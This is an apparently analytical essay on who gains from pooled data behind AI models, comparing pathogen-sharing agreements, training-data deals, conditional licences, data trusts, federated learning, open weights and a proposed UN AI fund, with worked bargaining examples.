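In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending out samples of the virus. It had shared a strain for public health, then learned that an Australian company had used it to develop a vaccine, which Indonesia might not be able to afford in a pandemic. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries supplied the viruses while rich ones got the vaccines. Critics replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because laboratories could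 miss the start of a pandemic.

Both arguments were sound. Many countries can use the information in a virus sample at once, so Indonesia lost nothing by sharing it, and sharing it could protect the whole world. But factories can make only a limited amount of vaccine in the first months of a pandemic, and rich countries had reserved much of it in advance. When a new flu virus spread in 2009, those countries got most of the early supply.

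WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework as a remedy in 2011. Manufacturers that receive samples sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO. Companies also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards the system. Countries that contribute samples got these promises because Indonesia had shown that it could withhold its own.

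The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it didn't apply to COVID-19. Its conditions also apply to physical samples. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days without a sample. Contributors, including people whose writing is on the open web, lose most of their bargaining power once the useful part of what they supply is a file anyone can download.

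The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the principle to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. On 1 May 2026 they agreed that they needed more time, according to WHO (2026). Poor countries still had no general guarantee of a share at that point, 19 years after Indonesia's refusal. WHO's members planned another round of talks for 6 to 17 July and were due to present the result in May 2027, or at a special session in 2026.

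### Who gets paid for the data behind chatbots

The data in general-purpose AI is harder to trace because developers disclose so little about it, but some payments are public. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 78 deals for training data between 2020 and 2025. Of the 24 major ones, only 7 pay the people who created the data. News Corp, for example, is to receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, but the deal pays nothing to its journalists. Kazlauskas founded Vana, a network through which people pool and sell their own data, so she has an interest in this argument. But the list relies on company filings, announcements and press reports, which others can check.

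Some creators do better. The publisher HarperCollins gets $5,000 for each book it licenses and splits the money equally with the author. The French newspaper *Le Monde* passes 25% of its income from such deals to its journalists, who won that share through their union.

Even a fair division of the money would bring most contributors very little. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to what its users write. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when the deal began, so an equal split would have given each of them roughly 80 cents a year. Ordinary contributors can gain much only through what they can do with the models.

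Payment can also make contributors more dependent on the developer. News Corp receives part of its fee as credit for using OpenAI's models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a publisher that uses such credits to build its own products will find it harder to leave the developer. The usual accounting would count this deal as a gain for News Corp, but it may also give OpenAI some control over the company.

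The largest known payment to authors came from a lawsuit that Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees, and authors generally share that money with their publishers. Anthropic was facing a trial for downloading pirated copies, though people often describe the settlement as payment for training data. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission. Under that ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the authors nothing more, though other courts may disagree.

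### Whether AI gives back to the commons

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI companies to the English landowners who turned common land into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude couldn't exist without text that people shared freely. Their developers hope to earn trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the text have so far received a few billion at most, mainly from the Anthropic settlement.

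Williams infers that the text accounts for most of the models' value because it cost an enormous amount to produce. This doesn't follow, because a paper that took years to write may add nothing to a model already trained on a thousand similar ones. The comparison with land is also imperfect, as Williams acknowledges. Enclosing a field stopped villagers from grazing cows on it, but training a model on scientific papers doesn't stop anyone from reading them.

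Williams's better argument is that AI strains the people who look after the commons. Many people can use the same text without depleting it, but editors have limited time, and AI makes it easy to produce poor contributions that volunteers then have to check. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models, and Williams cites a count of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. If editors and reviewers give up, the shared pool will get worse for everyone, including the AI companies.

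The reply is that AI also gives something back, such as the "staggering array" of new mathematical results Williams mentions, which anyone can read and build on. He considers comparing AI companies to fertiliser companies, which sell something that makes the land more productive, but objects that the companies work for profit and scholars mostly don't. This objection is about fairness and doesn't show that scholars are worse off, just as a fertiliser company's profits don't make the harvest smaller. Scholars would have more reason to worry if they came to depend on a product whose seller could raise the price or refuse to supply them.

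Users seem to gain a lot as well. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million adult users, many times what American users were paying for it. Answers to hypothetical questions are only a rough guide, and the total doesn't subtract what translators or illustrators lose when AI does their work. But the estimate supports the claim that owners keep only part of the value their systems create.

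### Which countries use AI

The people who gain as users may not live where the data came from. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year, though use grew in both groups. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, 64%, and the United States had 28%. Microsoft bases its figures on data from its own products and adjusts them for other devices, so they are less certain for countries where most people go online by phone.

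Anthropic's figures from September 2025 show larger differences between countries in the use of its own product, Claude. Israel's share of Claude use was seven times its share of the world's working-age people, while India's was about a quarter of its share and Nigeria's was a fifth. Use of cheaper or free chatbots is probably more evenly spread.

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Fewer jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, 4.5% compared with 14.2%. But nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two thirds have no dependable internet access. A school without power can't use a model, even one trained on the local language. The World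 Bank recommends small, cheap tools that each country adapts to local conditions.

### What separates the cases

The benefits of pooled data spread most widely when the product was as easy to copy as the data. Sharing a monsoon forecast or a predicted protein structure with one more person costs almost nothing, so nobody had to decide who should go without. Vaccines were scarce, and they went first to the countries that could pay earliest. Chatbots are in between, because anyone can copy a published model, but the computing power for every answer costs money.

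Who gained also depended on whether users had alternatives. Google can't take NeuralGCM back from India, and the open Protein Data Bank let other researchers build a substitute for AlphaFold 3. People who can run an open-weight general-purpose model have similar protection.

Although the data and models were free, someone still had to deliver the result. In India, this was a ministry that had a list of phone numbers and a reason to help farmers. A company might have built the same service, but farmers who gain a dollar or so a month can't pay much for it, so the poorest users will often depend on a government or a charity.

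Where the product was scarce, contributors received a share only after a contract entitled them to one. Indonesia could force such a contract because it still had samples that others needed, but most people whose text is in a chatbot's training data gave up that leverage when they published it.

The monsoon forecasts and AlphaFold 2 are the strongest examples of pooled data helping people around the world, and in both cases the developers had given up the power to cut users off. These examples support the claim that benefits can spread, but not that concentrated control therefore matters less, because the benefits were most secure where control was least concentrated.

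## Choosing an arrangement that gives contributors a say

Supplying data doesn't in itself give contributors control over a model. They can get some control if they can withhold something the developer still needs, or if a contract gives them rights or copies that the developer can't take back. The terms they can negotiate depend largely on how much the developer would lose if they refused to contribute.

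### What a refusal would cost

A model's error tends to fall slowly as its training data grows. Suppose, for illustration, that

error = c × D^−0.1,

where D is the amount of data and c is a constant. If contributors withdraw 10% of the data, the error becomes 0.9^−0.1 = 1.011 times as large, a rise of about 1%. The same calculation for other shares gives the following results.

| Share of the data withdrawn | Rise in error |
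|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.00001% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 26% |

One person who leaves has no leverage, because nobody at the company would notice. A coalition has more, and its leverage grows faster than its membership. Suppose ten groups each supply a tenth of the data. The model's error rises by 1.1% if one group leaves and by 26% if nine leave, compared with the roughly 10% you would get by adding up nine single departures.

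But a successful boycott also gives each group more reason to leave it. When nine of the ten groups are boycotting, any one that returns doubles the developer's data and cuts the error by 6.7%. The same group would cut the error by only 1% if the other nine were already contributing. The developer can therefore afford to offer a returning group about six times what it would have paid that group before the boycott.

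The formula also treats all data as interchangeable. Suppose an archive holds only 0.01% of a developer's text but 90% of its text in one small language. If the archive withdraws, the overall error rises by 0.001%, but the error in that language could rise by 26%, or by less if the model can learn from related languages. An irreplaceable source can therefore have a lot of leverage, provided the developer wants to serve the people who need that data.

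A contributor's threat to withdraw works best for data that the developer doesn't have yet, such as next year's news. Withdrawing data it has already supplied can't remove what a finished model has learned, and the developer may have kept a copy.

### Bargaining together

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers and artists need to negotiate with AI companies as groups. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Vincent et al. want trusted intermediaries to bargain over how developers may use the data and what they must report, as well as over money.

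Competition law is one obstacle, since publishers who agree on a price could look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to state clearly which joint negotiations are legal. They also fear that market power could concentrate without any natural limit, because companies that combine would have more power than the total they had separately. For data, the formula above gives some reason to doubt this, since ten times as much data would cut the error by only 21%.

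Hollywood's unions have shown that a coalition can win terms on AI. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America got an agreement that bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that the actors' union won consent and payment rules for digital replicas. But the writers' leverage came from refusing to work, and the studios already had decades of their scripts. The agreement left open whether studios could train AI on those scripts.

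Measuring the value of each contribution more accurately wouldn't fix contributors' weak bargaining power. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reliable valuations would help people compare offers, but even publishers have little power if the industry can do without licences. Developers can also make providing data a condition of using a service people need. As of early 2026, for example, publishers could opt out of Google's AI-written search summaries only by disappearing from its search results.

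### Why one person's data is cheap

People also sell their data for too little because other people's data already reveals much of it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers prices.

Suppose a company wants DNA samples from a brother and sister who each value their genetic privacy at $100, and either sample reveals 80% of what the company wants to know about the other sibling. If the sister expects her brother to sell, she expects to lose $80 worth of privacy anyway, so selling her own sample costs her only another $20. She accepts an offer of $25, and her brother does the same for the same reason. Each has received $25 for privacy worth $100 to them. If each sample is worth $60 to the company, it gains $120 of value while the siblings lose $200 of privacy, so the sale does more harm than good.

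Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't correct these low prices and may make matters worse. They propose that an intermediary handle the data before a platform gets it. The siblings could also protect themselves by deciding together, which is another argument for collective bargaining.

A developer can sometimes infer data without the owner's cooperation. Zable and Verhulst describe a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers accurate countdowns for red lights. The city kept the timings on a protected network, but the company inferred them from where and when vehicles stopped. A contract covering only access to the official timings would have given the city no say over the app.

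### Data that developers can make or buy

Developers can partly replace contributors' data with synthetic data generated by existing models. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training strengthens whatever works. Neither method needs much new text from the public. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that computing power can replace some data this way, but that synthetic data can't fully replace varied real data for rare cases and new fields. For example, a model can't generate accurate scans of patients with a rare disease, or an accurate account of what happened in a town last week.

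Developers also pay people to create data that isn't available elsewhere. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce specialised training data, has annualised revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Bargaining power is therefore moving from people who have already published something to people who can still supply something scarce. A retired doctor who can mark a model's diagnoses may be paid well, but that gives her no influence over who uses the model.

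### Comparing the arrangements

Asking contributors for their opinions, as companies often do, does not give them a share of control. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses a ladder of participation that the planner Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969 for city residents. Informing and consulting people are on the middle rungs, and only the top rungs give them power over the decision. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI projects usually reach the middle rungs at best.

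The control an arrangement gives contributors depends partly on who holds the weights, who can stop a use, and who can leave with something of value.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop a use | Who can leave with something of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open commons | Each developer that trains on the data | Almost nobody | Everyone keeps the data, but not the developer's model |
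| Conditional licence | Usually the developer | The data's owner, if it can detect and prove a breach | The owner keeps the data |
| Trust or cooperative | Usually the developer | Trustees or members, before they release the data | Members can keep their data out of future projects |
| Federated learning | The coordinator, and participants if the agreement allows it | Mostly the coordinator | Participants keep their data, and sometimes a model |
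| Jointly built model | The partners | The partners, until they publish the weights | Any partner with a copy |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody | Everyone |

### Commons and conditional licences

An open commons such as Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its contents, so contributors can't refuse a developer they dislike. Zable and Verhulst's experts thought AI was straining this arrangement. Contributors can no longer see who reuses their work once it is in training data, and licences that require something in return are hard to enforce when machines copy millions of pages.

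Copying also costs the commons money. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. It has since signed up Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as customers for a fast, reliable feed of its articles. The articles are still free, but the foundation can charge for the feed. This income could help sustain the commons, but it gives Wikipedia's editors no say over the companies' models.

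A conditional licence allows some uses and forbids others. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses one of the best known. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori for Te Hiku in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Its licence treats the organisation as a guardian of the data rather than an owner, and requires that benefits go back to the community the data came from. When an American company offered to pay for Māori recordings, Te Hiku refused.

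In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that it classified as Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori speakers. A licence binds people who get the data from its owner, but it can't stop a developer from using other Māori recordings online. Te Hiku still controls its own tools, mostly because it keeps the recordings and the weights on its own machines.

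The Nwulite Obodo licence, which researchers at the University of Pretoria developed with partners in Kenya, lets users in Africa and other developing countries have data free but requires users in rich countries to give something back to the community that contributed it. A Nigerian start-up could use a Yoruba dataset that a large American company would have to bargain for. But the licence is only a few years old, and the community would have to discover that a company had used the dataset before it could demand anything, which is difficult because developers' summaries of their training data are vague.

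### Trusts and cooperatives

In a data trust, trustees decide who may use the data and have a duty to act in the interests of the people it came from. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. Both solve part of the bargaining problem, because a developer has to negotiate with one organisation rather than with thousands of people separately.

MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, lets members choose which research projects may use their records and gives each member one vote. It has supported useful studies but remains small. UK Biobank, a charity with health data from half a million volunteers, works more like a trust. Its managers decide who gets access, and volunteers don't vote on those decisions. Volunteers can withdraw from future research but can't undo completed studies. Some 30,000 researchers use the data, according to the United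 Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

No trust or cooperative has yet forced a leading AI developer to share control of a general-purpose model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe data unions, which also bargain for their members, as still experimental. An organisation that represents patients with a rare disease has a better chance of winning a share of control than one that represents ordinary internet users, because the developer can't easily get the patients' data elsewhere.

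### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. Researchers at Google introduced the standard method in 2016. A coordinator sends a model to each participant, who trains it on local data and returns the changed weights. The coordinator then averages them:

new weights = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K,

where w₁ is the set of weights from the first participant, n₁ is the number of examples that participant has, n is the total number of examples and K is the number of participants. The coordinator sends out the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

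Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, and return 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90 for one particular weight. The new value is

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.51.

The smallest hospital wanted a much higher value, but it supplied a tenth of the scans and has little effect on the result. If it leaves, the average becomes 0.47.

The hospitals keep their scans, but the useful knowledge from them goes into the model's weights. The coordinator picks the type of model, decides who may join and how much each participant's contribution counts, and chooses when to stop training and what to do with the finished model. A hospital can refuse another round of training, which gives it more leverage than it would have after handing over its scans. But it can't take back what the model learned in earlier rounds.

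The method works well technically. In 2022, researchers published a model for outlining brain tumours that 71 hospitals and research centres on six continents had jointly trained on scans of 6,314 patients. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target.

Participants can also keep control if they negotiate it from the start. Between 2019 and 2022, ten rival drug companies used federated learning to predict how molecules behave. They shared the central part of the model, and each company kept its own final part private. Every company got a model it could use, though the gains in accuracy were modest. People whose phones help train Google's keyboard also receive the shared model, but Google decides what the model does. The drug companies had lawyers, engineers, and data that the others wanted, and these mattered more to their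 control than the formula for averaging model updates.

### Models that several partners build

Contributors who build a model themselves don't have to bargain with a developer. More than a thousand researchers from over 60 countries did this with BLOOM, an open-weight language model that covers 46 human languages. The project chose its data in public, and a French public supercomputer provided the computing power. BLOOM came out in July 2022, but much smaller models from Meta outperformed it within a year. The collaboration had organised itself as a temporary workshop, so it had no permanent staff or budget to train a successor.

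Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence launched a more recent attempt, Latam-GPT, in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, who contributed text about the region's history, law and culture. It cost about $550,000 to develop, which is tiny by industry standards. The team saved money by starting from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and renting computers from Amazon, and plans to use a university supercomputer in northern Chile for later versions. The partners control the regional data and the finished weights, but they had no say over the original Llama model, and their low budget depended on Meta's decision to publish it.

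Public developers can also respect refusals that companies ignore. The Swiss team behind Apertus removed text from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages it had collected before the owners opted out. This gives website owners a say, although Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models.

The United Nations panel thinks developing AI has become so expensive that coalitions of countries may have to pool their data, money, computing power, energy and staff. BLOOM's history suggests that these coalitions also need a commitment to pay for the next version of their model.

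### What open weights allow

A clinic that runs an open-weight model can keep its patients' records on its own computers, and the developer can't cut off its access to the model. For the same reason, the developer can't cut off a fraudster who removes the model's safeguards.

This trade-off makes it hard to recommend open weights for every model. The benefit of permanent access easily outweighs the risk of misuse for a model that translates school textbooks, but if a model can design a dangerous virus, a single bad user could do more harm than all the good users could make up for. The panel warns that the security gap between open and closed models will matter more as open-weight models gain dangerous abilities.

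Its comparison also separates open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers publish some of the materials needed to reproduce the model, such as the training data. The panel rates outsiders' control as slightly higher for open-source models than for open-weight ones, but it rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for both. Once a developer has published the weights, also publishing the training data may therefore give contributors more control with little extra risk of misuse. Health data is an exception, because publishing it would expose patients' private information.

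Access to an open model's weights also gives people no right to the next version, and the developer can stop publishing whenever it likes. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Vincent and colleagues add that people need capital to profit from an open model. A small clinic can download the same file as a large cloud company, but only the cloud company can run it for millions of customers.

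### The proposed Global Fund on AI

Many countries lack the staff and computers to use any of these arrangements. The UN's 2025 financing report proposes a Global Fund for AI to help them, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, a first group of countries would get basic computing power, datasets, training, and the ability to adapt existing models. If the fund eventually covered all 92 countries the report counts as vulnerable, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. This is 20 to 60 times the cost of Latam-GPT, but far too little for a frontier model.

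The fund has made slow progress. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations (UN News, 2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, although a related UN network for sharing AI skills had grown to 27 centres (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

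In July McNeil objected that the fund could spread AI without reducing concentration. If large technology firms contribute computing power, models and training instead of money, countries may get more AI but become more dependent on those firms. The UN's own report lends his objection some support, suggesting that companies could offer countries cheap or at-cost services in return for access to new markets and a chance to recruit local talent. A ministry that builds its health service on free cloud credits may have little choice but to pay when the credits run out.

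The best reply is that countries need some capacity before they can exercise any control. A government without AI specialists can't check a supplier's claims, write a sensible law or run an open-weight model. According to the UN's report, the fund would help officials make policy and help negotiate international standards, as well as use AI. If companies want access to new markets, countries can bargain with that access as well as with their data. They could demand copies of the weights or the right to inspect a model in return.

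This reply works only if the fund pays for things that countries keep. Trained staff, local datasets, computers and downloaded weights remain useful if a company withdraws, but free accounts and cloud credits don't. Even a well-designed fund wouldn't do much about concentration at the frontier, since $3 billion is less than 1% of the value of the computing deals that Anthropic alone may have signed in eleven months. McNeil is right that reducing that concentration would take other measures.

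The fund's own rules could give recipients a say. The proposal includes representatives of the beneficiaries on a steering committee with donors and UN agencies, but doesn't specify how voting would work. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN's report uses as a model, has a stronger safeguard. If its board can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in both the donors' group and the group that represents recipient countries and communities, so either group can block it.

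### A ten-country health pool under two contracts

Suppose ten countries each have a million chest X-rays, and a company wants to use them to train a model that detects tuberculosis. The company offers the countries a choice of two contracts.

Under the product contract, public clinics in all ten countries can use the model free for ten years, and the countries share 3% of sales elsewhere. The company controls everything else. The shared-control contract offers the same free use but a smaller share of sales. It also gives copies of the weights to two public institutes that act for all ten countries, and lets any four countries veto a new use of the model.

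| Event | Product contract | Shared-control contract |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic wants to use the model this year | Free | Free |
| The ten years end | The company sets the price | The institutes can run their own copy |
| The company wants to sell the model to life insurers | The company decides | Four countries can stop it |
| The company goes bankrupt | Clinics may lose the model | The institutes can keep it running |
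| A country leaves the pool | It loses free access, and the model keeps what it learned from the country's scans | It can keep a copy under the contract, but the model still keeps what it learned |

The difference in control between the contracts appears when the company and the countries disagree. Anyone who compared only first-year benefits would rate the contracts as equal or prefer the one with more money.

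A veto over new uses is especially valuable for health data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are reusing brain recordings from old clinical studies to train general models, some of them commercial. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. If the X-ray model is as adaptable, the company could find a new use for it with very little new data. The countries would then gain little by withholding new scans, so they would need rights over the weights.

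The number of votes needed for a veto also matters. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless new use and a 60% chance of objecting to a harmful one, and they decide independently. If one objection were enough, the countries would block about 65% of harmless uses. If a veto required four objections, they would block about 1% of harmless uses and still stop about 94% of harmful ones. Real governments influence one another, and the company could offer some of them favours, so the veto would be less reliable in practice.

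Extra copies of the weights make a leak more likely. If every holder has an independent 2% chance of a leak each year, the yearly risk is 2% with only the company, about 6% with the company and two institutes, and about 20% with the company and all ten countries. A leaked tuberculosis model wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it might reveal something about the patients whose scans it learned from. Giving copies to two institutes rather than all ten countries is a reasonable compromise.

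The veto also needs support from other clauses. The countries can't block a use they don't know about, so they need the right to inspect the company's records. The company could train a new model on the old one's answers and claim that the veto doesn't cover it, so the contract should extend the veto to any model derived from the first. The countries should test the veto early by blocking a small trial use and checking that the company stops.

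Whether they can get this contract depends on their alternatives and the company's. Under the earlier formula, if the company already has 90 million similar scans, losing the pool would raise its error by about 1%, and it might refuse the contract. If it has only 10 million, its error would rise by 7%. The countries can ask for much more if the pool contains nearly all the available scans of a particular form of tuberculosis. They should negotiate before they hand over any scans, or use federated learning so that they can still refuse the next round of training.

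Shared control also costs money. Suppose the two institutes cost $5 million a year in total, or $50 million over the ten free years. If the company then charges $2 a scan, the clinics' 20 million scans a year would cost $40 million. The institutes could run their own copy for 10 cents a scan, which would bring their total cost to $7 million a year and save the countries $33 million a year. Those savings would cover the initial $50 million less than two years after the free period ended.

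If a rival sold an equally good model for 25 cents a scan, buying from it would cost the countries $5 million a year, $2 million less than keeping the institutes and running their own copy. The countries would then have to decide whether a veto and a model that nobody can take away are worth the extra $2 million a year.
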